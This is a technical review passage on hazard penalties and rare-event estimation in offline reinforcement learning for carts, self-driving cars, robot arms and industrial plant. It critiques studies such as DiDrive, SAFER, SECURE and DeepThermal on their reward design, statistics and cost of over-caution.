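Suppose 1,000 short trips contain no falls, but on 50 of them the cart came within 1 m of the edge. On those trips it went an average of 0.2 m past the 1 m mark, and a fall means going 1 m past it. With $\xi=0$, the estimated chance of a fall is $0.05\times e^{-5}$, or about one in 3,000 trips. Counting falls gives only an upper bound of one in 333.

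But the estimate depends heavily on the shape parameter $\xi$. With the same average of 0.2 m, $\xi=0.2$ gives one fall in about 1,150 trips, $\xi=-0.2$ gives one in about 155,000, and $\xi=-0.25$ rules out a fall altogether. Fifty near misses are too few to distinguish these cases, since the standard error of $\xi$ would be about 0.14. Censoring makes the problem worse, because if a supervisor always stops the cart half a metre from the edge, the recorded distances reflect the supervisor's habits as well as the cart's behaviour.

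*Extreme Risk Mitigation in Reinforcement Learning using Extreme Value Theory* (Somavaji NS, Wang and colleagues, 2023) models the tail of the return distribution that its critic learns. In its experiments, simulated robots had a 3% or 5% chance of a penalty at each step they spent in certain states, such as moving at high speed. With the modelled tail, a running robot spent 2.9% of its steps in the risky range, compared with 17% to 41% for three methods without it, and earned almost the same reward as the best alternative. A walking robot also entered the risky range less often, but it earned less than a third of the best alternative's reward.

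A penalty with a 5% chance of occurring at each step is not very rare, because a robot that spends 100 steps in the risky range will almost certainly receive one. Somavaji NS and colleagues also fit the tail to returns drawn from the critic's own estimates, so a hazard missing from those estimates will be missing from the tail too. Their argument that the method reduces random error is also weaker than it looks. At the 98th percentile, their formulas imply a 49-fold drop in variance, but only if there are as many samples above the threshold as in the whole dataset. Only 4% of returns lie above it, and correcting for this cuts the variance by only about half, even if the threshold is known exactly.

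More recently, in finance, Davar and colleagues used extreme value theory to train policies that hedge the risk of a stock option, but their method had to evaluate the policy again for each of its parameters. In October 2026, Pérez Mendoza and Godin removed this limitation in *Deep catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning*, which made it practical to train neural networks. They compared the extreme-value estimate with an ordinary CVaR estimate at $\alpha=0.001$. The two policies performed almost equally well on typical price paths. On the most extreme 0.1% of paths, the average loss was 10.03 with extreme value theory and 17.49 without it. The advantage persisted when they cut the number of training paths from 400,000 to 50,000.

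Pérez Mendoza and Godin caution that this does not show an equal reduction in overall risk. The training data also contained the hazard. The losses came mainly from sudden price jumps, which occur in about 2.5% of the simulated paths with their settings, or more than 1,000 paths in the smallest training set. All three extreme-value methods learned from simulations that could produce new data on demand. None of these experiments used a fixed log or a physical machine.

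### Hazards that leave no trace

Two hypothetical sites have the same layout. The ground beside the drop is solid at the first site, but at the second it gives way without warning on 0.1% of short trips. Each site has a log of 300 short trips and 300 long ones, with no falls or near misses. We would expect such a log from the first site, but it also has a 74% chance of occurring at the second.

An algorithm that receives only the log can't distinguish the two sites, so it produces the same controller for both. If that controller takes the short route, the cart at the second site will eventually fall. If it takes the long route, the first site loses 2 points per trip with no benefit. Neither CVaR nor extreme value theory changes this, because the worst recorded trips are the same at both sites. Davar and colleagues acknowledge that the most extreme outcomes may lie outside the range of the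 data because they haven't happened yet.

The designers need information from outside the log. A survey of the ground would distinguish the two sites, and they could write the result as a rule for PROCO. They could also send a weighted, unoccupied cart along the edge many times, as Jiang and colleagues had professional drivers steer towards an obstacle to collect collisions. If the ground gives way on 0.1% of trips, they would need about 3,000 trips for a 95% chance of seeing it happen at least once.

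## How well have these methods worked on vehicles, robots and industrial plant?

Most realistic tests involve driving, because large recordings of traffic exist and a simulator can show how a new controller would behave. The penalties are mostly hand-written, and in several studies software drove the recorded vehicles. Fewer tests involve robots and industrial plant, but more of them ran on a real machine.

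### Recorded traffic and time to collision

*From Imitation to Optimization* (Guillen-Perez, 2025) compared cloning with conservative Q-learning, using about 200,000 nine-second recordings of real traffic from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset. Guillen-Perez describes the recordings as expert human driving, but the actions come from the path of a self-driving car, so software may have chosen some of them.

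The hazard penalty is hand-written. It depends on the time to collision, which is how long the car would take to hit the vehicle ahead if both kept their current speeds. The penalty starts at 2.5 seconds and grows quadratically as the time gets shorter. The reward for each step is

$$R=\tanh\left(\frac{2\,r_{\text{route}}-5\,p_{\text{safety}}-3\,p_{\text{comfort}}}{10}\right)$$

where $r_{\text{route}}$ rewards progress along the route, $p_{\text{safety}}$ is the time-to-collision penalty and $p_{\text{comfort}}$ penalises harsh acceleration and turning. The function tanh keeps the reward between −1 and 1, which steadies training but flattens large penalties. Weighted sums of −30 and −60 give rewards of −0.995 and −0.99999, so the controller has almost no reason to prefer the first. The reward also contains no penalty for a collision itself, or for a pedestrian or a vehicle approaching from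 the side.

In a simulator with 1,000 unseen scenes, the best controller trained by behavior cloning collided in 31.1% of scenes and succeeded in 17.3%. A controller with the same network architecture, trained with conservative Q-learning, collided in 4.1% and succeeded in 54.4%. The Q-learning controller failed in at least 41.5% of scenes without crashing or leaving the road.

The experiment doesn't show how much of this improvement came from the penalty, since conservative Q-learning also assigns low value to unfamiliar actions. Training a version without the time-to-collision term would have separated the two effects. The cloned controller was a weak baseline, because training with squared error made it average different actions for the same state. Both controllers received ten points from the path the recorded car later took, which is more exact guidance than a navigation system gives.

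Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Roadside Units Enhance Intersection Safety?*, tested a similar penalty in a trial with real vehicles, in which a roadside computer controls several connected cars at an intersection. They first trained the controller offline on recorded traffic from real intersections, using conservative Q-learning with an added cloning term. At each step, each pair of nearby vehicles incurs a penalty of $2e^{-T/3}$, where $T$ is the time to collision in seconds, and a crash incurs a penalty of 50. For a pair one second from a crash, the penalty is 1.4 per step, which equals the reward a car gets for about 3 m of progress.

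Yu and colleagues mistakenly calculate $T$ in this penalty from the size of the relative velocity and ignore its direction, so a car pulling away from a slower one gets the same penalty as a car closing in on it at the same rate. Anyone who reads the formula can find this error, which would be much harder to spot in a neural network.

After the offline stage, the controller learned by trial and error in CARLA, a driving simulator. The full method converged in about 250 episodes, while training without the offline stage took more than 800. In trials on a university campus, the system kept a stopping distance of 8.5 m from pedestrians. That distance depended on the roadside sensors and the later training as well as the offline penalty, so it is weak evidence for the effect of the penalty alone.

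### DiDrive and a fixed penalty of 100

In *DiDrive*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) recorded 1.1 million steps of driving in CARLA. An expert program produced 80% of the data and random exploration the other 20%. The reward at each step is roughly the car's speed, up to a desired speed, minus small amounts for drifting from the lane centre and for sideways acceleration. A collision subtracts 100 from the reward, as does leaving the road.

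The crash penalty of 100 is small compared with the reward for driving. In light traffic, the finished controller earned an average of 4,903 in episodes of up to 1,000 steps, or about 4.9 per step, so it could earn back the penalty in about 20 steps. With a discount factor of 0.99, the discounted future reward from continuing to drive is about 490. If a crash ends the episode, the car loses this reward as well as the 100, so most of the deterrent comes from the lost future reward. A car stuck in traffic has less future reward to lose, so the explicit penalty matters more.

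Most of these rewards are small, but a few are −100. Guo and colleagues argue that these rare large values make value estimates unstable. DiDrive gives more weight to the better actions in the log, much as COptiDICE does, but it limits the effect of extreme values in three ways. Its loss grows at most quadratically with an action's advantage, whereas in other versions the loss grows exponentially. It also caps the error that any one sample can contribute, and it averages the networks' estimates over successive training steps. At run time, a diffusion model proposes 32 actions, and the controller takes the one with the highest average value across a group of critics.

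The cap may steady training, but it also limits the influence of extreme samples, including collisions, so setting it too low could weaken the penalty. Averaging the critics reduces random error without lowering the scores of actions they disagree on.

The table shows how often each method drove for 1,000 steps without colliding or leaving the road. All the methods used the same data and reward.

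| Method | 20 other vehicles | 40 other vehicles | 60 other vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|
| OptiDICE | 21% | 20% | 17% |
| Implicit Q-learning | 77% | 56% | 33% |
| Conservative Q-learning | 86% | 83% | 74% |
| Diffusion-QL | 90% | 85% | 77% |
| DiDrive | 92% | 88% | 85% |

OptiDICE also reweights recorded actions but lacks DiDrive's safeguards, so its poor results support the concern about extreme values. DiDrive's lead over Diffusion-QL is less certain. With 100 episodes per setting, even the gap between 85% and 77% could easily be due to chance.

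A car could also pass this test without moving. TD3+BC, an offline method that adds a cloning term to ordinary reinforcement learning, succeeded in 87% of episodes in light traffic but earned less than a fifth of DiDrive's reward. It alternated between accelerating too hard and almost stopping. In light traffic, DiDrive drove an average of 286 m per episode and failed in 8% of episodes, or about once every 3.6 km.

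### SEG-Parking and departures from an expert

Yang, Peng and Ma (2025), in *SEG-Parking*, recorded 300 parking attempts in CARLA by an expert, which was a route planner with an automatic controller. At each step, there was a 20% chance that a random command replaced the expert's action. The reward includes a penalty for collisions and a constant penalty whenever the executed action differs from the expert's by more than a set amount.

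This works only if the log contains the expert's choice alongside the action the car took. In an ordinary log of human driving, these are the same, so the difference is always zero and the penalty never applies. A site could use the idea if a supervisor recorded a preferred action for each step of a machine's own driving. Even then, the penalty would treat a harmless departure from the supervisor's choice, such as a slight turn in an empty aisle, like one that sends the machine into a parked vehicle.

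The table shows collisions in simulated parking attempts, 144 at spaces that appeared as targets in the data and 144 at spaces that did not.

| Method | Collisions, familiar spaces | Collisions, new spaces |
|---|---|---|
| Cloning | 31 | 137 |
| TD3+BC | 12 | 105 |
| SEG-Parking | 2 | 7 |

SEG-Parking completed 92% to 98% of attempts in both groups, depending on whether another car was present and which car had priority. It was trained with conservative Q-learning, and Yang and colleagues attribute the result to that algorithm's penalty on unfamiliar actions. TD3+BC learned from the same dataset but collided often at new spaces, which supports their explanation. The comparisons don't isolate the penalty for departing from the expert, so its contribution is unknown.

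### SAFER and learned collision risk

In *SAFER*, Qu, Huang and colleagues (2026) built a controller that learns to predict collisions. Its first dataset contains 22 million steps in the CARLA driving simulator, with 30,566 collisions. The drivers were all programs rather than people, one expert and 13 less trained, and some recordings include deliberate mistakes such as late braking. Only the first stage of training is offline, because the controller then learns from its own simulated driving.

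A world model predicts the next 1.6 seconds for each of many candidate action sequences. A risk network then estimates $p_k$, the probability that a collision has happened by step $k$. The planner favours sequences with a high value of

$$\text{predicted return}-50\times\frac1{16}\sum_{k=1}^{16}p_k$$

The penalty is larger when the predicted collision is sooner. It is 50 when the network predicts with certainty a collision at the first step, and about 3 when it predicts one only at the last step.

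Hard braking usually accompanies danger in the recordings, so the risk network could learn to treat braking as the hazard, as the braking detector did. To prevent this, Qu and colleagues copy each recorded sequence, add braking to the copy, and penalise the network if it assigns the copy a higher risk than the original. This correction assumes that braking never makes a collision more likely. They had to drop it for online training in the simulator MetaDrive, where other cars follow recorded paths and can hit a slowing car from behind.

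The next table shows the effect of each stage on 228 test episodes in CARLA. An episode counts as blocked if the car gets stuck for 90 seconds. The driving score is the share of the route completed, reduced by a factor for each collision or traffic offence.

| Controller | Pedestrian collisions per 100 km | Vehicle collisions per 100 km | Blocked episodes | Driving score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clone of the expert program | 19.5 | 27.9 | 14.9% | 0.65 |
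| Planner without the risk penalty | 20.6 | 31.7 | 7.0% | 0.62 |
| Planner with the risk penalty | 12.7 | 28.3 | 4.8% | 0.70 |
| After online training | 8.8 | 20.6 | 6.6% | 0.77 |
| After retraining with more pedestrian hazards | 5.5 | 16.0 | 11.0% | 0.80 |

The risk penalty cut pedestrian collisions by 38% without making the car get stuck more often. Qu and colleagues also replayed 200 recorded collisions, in which the drivers were the less-trained programs, and found that the planner braked harder than the recorded driver in 98.5% of them. The average predicted risk was 0.166 for the recorded drivers' actions, 0.016 for the cloned expert's and 0.013 for the planner's, so copying the expert would have achieved most of the reduction in predicted risk.

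The risk network predicted recorded collisions much better than those that happened while the controller was driving. One second before impact, it put the probability of a collision above 50% for at least 95% of the recorded collisions, and it raised no false alarms in 4,500 decisions on safe driving. But the final controller had 68 collisions while moving, and the network put the probability above 50% in the last 1.6 seconds for only about one in twenty of them. The planner avoids sequences that the network recognises as dangerous, so the remaining collisions are mostly ones that the network misses. Designers who test a hazard model only on old recordings will therefore tend to overestimate how well it works once a controller relies on it.

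Good results on this task also did not require a learned risk penalty. DreamerV3, a general method that trains a controller inside a world model, learned offline from the same recordings without a separate risk network. It scored 0.82, not significantly different from SAFER's 0.80, and had 1.1 pedestrian collisions per 100 km compared with SAFER's 5.5.

### What over-caution costs

After retraining with more pedestrian hazards, the controller was blocked in 11.0% of episodes, up from 6.6%, and completed 89.0% of routes, down from 93.4%. The increase from 15 blocked episodes to 25 could be due to chance, although Qu and colleagues also describe the retrained controller as more cautious.

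The collision rates imply that the test episodes covered roughly 310 km. Over that distance, the retrained controller would have about 23 fewer collisions and ten more blocked trips, avoiding about two collisions for each extra blocked trip. Most operators would probably accept that trade if a stuck car only caused a delay. It would be less attractive if the car stopped on a level crossing or in front of an ambulance, and the figures don't show how many blocked trips were like this.

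Hitting one pedestrian halves the driving score, so a car that hits someone and then finishes the route scores 0.5, the same as a car that stops for good halfway. Few people would consider those outcomes equally bad, but designers who tune a hazard penalty to maximise this score would be treating them that way, probably without noticing.

A controller can also lose most of its usefulness without becoming safer. Qu and colleagues list earlier MetaDrive results for TD3, a standard trial-and-error algorithm, with and without a penalty that training adjusts to meet a cost limit. With the penalty, the car completed 6.5% of the road on average and crashed in 22.8% of episodes, compared with 72.9% and 18.9% without it. Some of the crashes probably happened because the recorded traffic could not react to a slow car. Real drivers would usually brake, but a car that stops for no obvious reason is still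 a hazard to them.

A controller can get stuck even when it isn't too careful. In the CARLA tests, implicit Q-learning was blocked in 21.5% of episodes and TD3+BC in 30.3%, yet both hit other vehicles more often than SAFER did. Lowering a hazard penalty would not help a controller that stops because it hasn't learned how to continue.

### SECURE: users who show the robot what feels unsafe

In *Enhancing Safety in Learning from Demonstration Algorithms via Control Barrier Function Shielding*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2024) let people show a robot arm which states are close to dangerous. Their system, SECURE, learns from these demonstrations and from ordinary ones, then filters the robot's actions at run time instead of adding a penalty to the reward. People can demonstrate near-dangerous states without getting hurt, for example by moving their arm close to a stationary robot that is holding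 a cup of coffee, or by tilting the cup as far as seems acceptable.

A network $h(s)$ learns to be positive for safe states and negative for near-dangerous ones, by minimising

$$\sum_{s\in\text{safe}}\max(-h(s),0)+\sum_{s\in\text{near-dangerous}}\max(h(s),0)$$

At run time, the filter samples actions from the robot's policy and discards those that would make $h$ fall too quickly, as with the control barrier functions described earlier. It averages the remaining actions, or takes the safe action closest to the average if the average fails the test. The filter needs a model of how the robot moves, and it depends on how quickly $h$ changes, although the loss trains only the sign of $h$.

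In one experiment, a real robot arm cut food with a knife while a researcher's arm was nearby. SECURE finished the task in nine of ten episodes and never touched the researcher. A cloned controller finished seven and a second imitation method finished eight. Both touched the researcher's arm in all ten episodes. Neither had learned from the near-dangerous examples that SECURE used, so the result shows the value of having any hazard data. Ten episodes without contact are compatible with a true contact rate of up to 26%.

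In a study by Yang and colleagues, twelve people taught a robot to serve coffee while they reached for a book. The researchers trained one safety boundary on each person's examples and another on everyone's examples combined. With the combined boundary, one participant called the robot "overly safe" because it avoided an arm that was still far away, while another felt it was aiming the cup at their face. A boundary trained on pooled data can evidently be too strict for one person and too loose for another, and so can a takeover predictor trained on several supervisors. Participants commented more favourably on the personal boundaries, but the differences in ratings were not statistically significant.

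Yang and colleagues report strong performance even when half of the labels were wrong, which is hard to reconcile with the other simulation results. Their simulated datasets contained equal numbers of safe and near-dangerous states, so reversing half the labels at random would remove all information about which states are dangerous. If the robot still avoided danger, something other than the learned boundary must have been responsible.

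SECURE isn't offline reinforcement learning, and its near-dangerous examples come from people who deliberately demonstrated danger. Routine logs rarely contain such examples, and Yang and colleagues note that collecting them could be unsafe in tasks such as driving.

### Power stations and data centres

The clearest cases of offline reinforcement learning in regular use are in industrial plant. *DeepThermal* (2021), by Zhan, Xu and colleagues, describes a system that adjusts combustion in coal-fired power units. Several of them also developed Constraints Penalized Q-Learning. The team trained a model of combustion on historical operating data and used it to generate extra training steps. The algorithm discards generated steps where the model seems unreliable and lowers the reward of those that lie far from the recorded data.

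The reward combines combustion efficiency with lower nitrogen oxide emissions. The hazard costs are hand-written and reflect engineering limits, such as safe furnace pressure, and a Lagrange multiplier sets their weight. Four large power plants in China adopted the system. In tests on a working unit at three levels of output, combustion efficiency rose by 0.3% to 0.5% within about an hour. These gains are small but worth having because a large unit burns so much coal. They don't measure how much the hazard costs contributed to safety.

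Some of the same researchers later applied offline reinforcement learning to cooling in a working data centre. *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reports that it reduced the cooling system's energy use by 14% to 21%. The controller never broke a safety or operating limit during 2,000 hours of tests. If the hours were independent, the 95% upper bound on the violation rate would be about one every 670 hours, or 13 a year. This is much stronger evidence than a few dozen simulated episodes, although a site where a single violation could be disastrous would need more.

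Both applications avoid the hardest part of the problem, because sensors measure pressure and temperature directly and engineers already know the limits. Learned penalties are more useful where such sensors and known limits are lacking.

### Learned and hand-written penalties on the same task

Direct comparisons appear to be scarce. Jiang and colleagues' work on emergency manoeuvres is a partial comparison, because the hazard critic that did better still relied on a hand-written measure of distance and stability.

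The SAFER tests also partly compare learned and hand-written penalties. The planner's reward already included a hand-written crash penalty equal to 1 plus the car's speed in metres per second. Adding the risk network's learned penalty raised the driving score by 0.08, a statistically significant improvement. But the hand-written penalty for a crash at 8 m/s was only 9, while the learned penalty could reach 50, so a larger hand-written penalty might have produced some of the same improvement.

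Yang and colleagues compared a learned boundary between safe and unsafe states with one that experts had designed for a simple simulated vehicle. The learned boundary, trained on 1,600 states labelled by the expert-designed one, classified 98.1% of safe states and 95.9% of unsafe states correctly. The test shows that a network can reproduce a known rule from examples, but not that people's behaviour would provide equally good labels.

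Deployments that learn both the controller and the hazard penalty entirely from human logs seem to be rarer still. DeepThermal ran on real industrial plant, but engineers supplied its limits, and WHIRL's robot hand kept learning while it worked. The humanoid robot in *ROVE* comes closer, but its designers set the size of the penalty by hand and collected new recordings between rounds of training.
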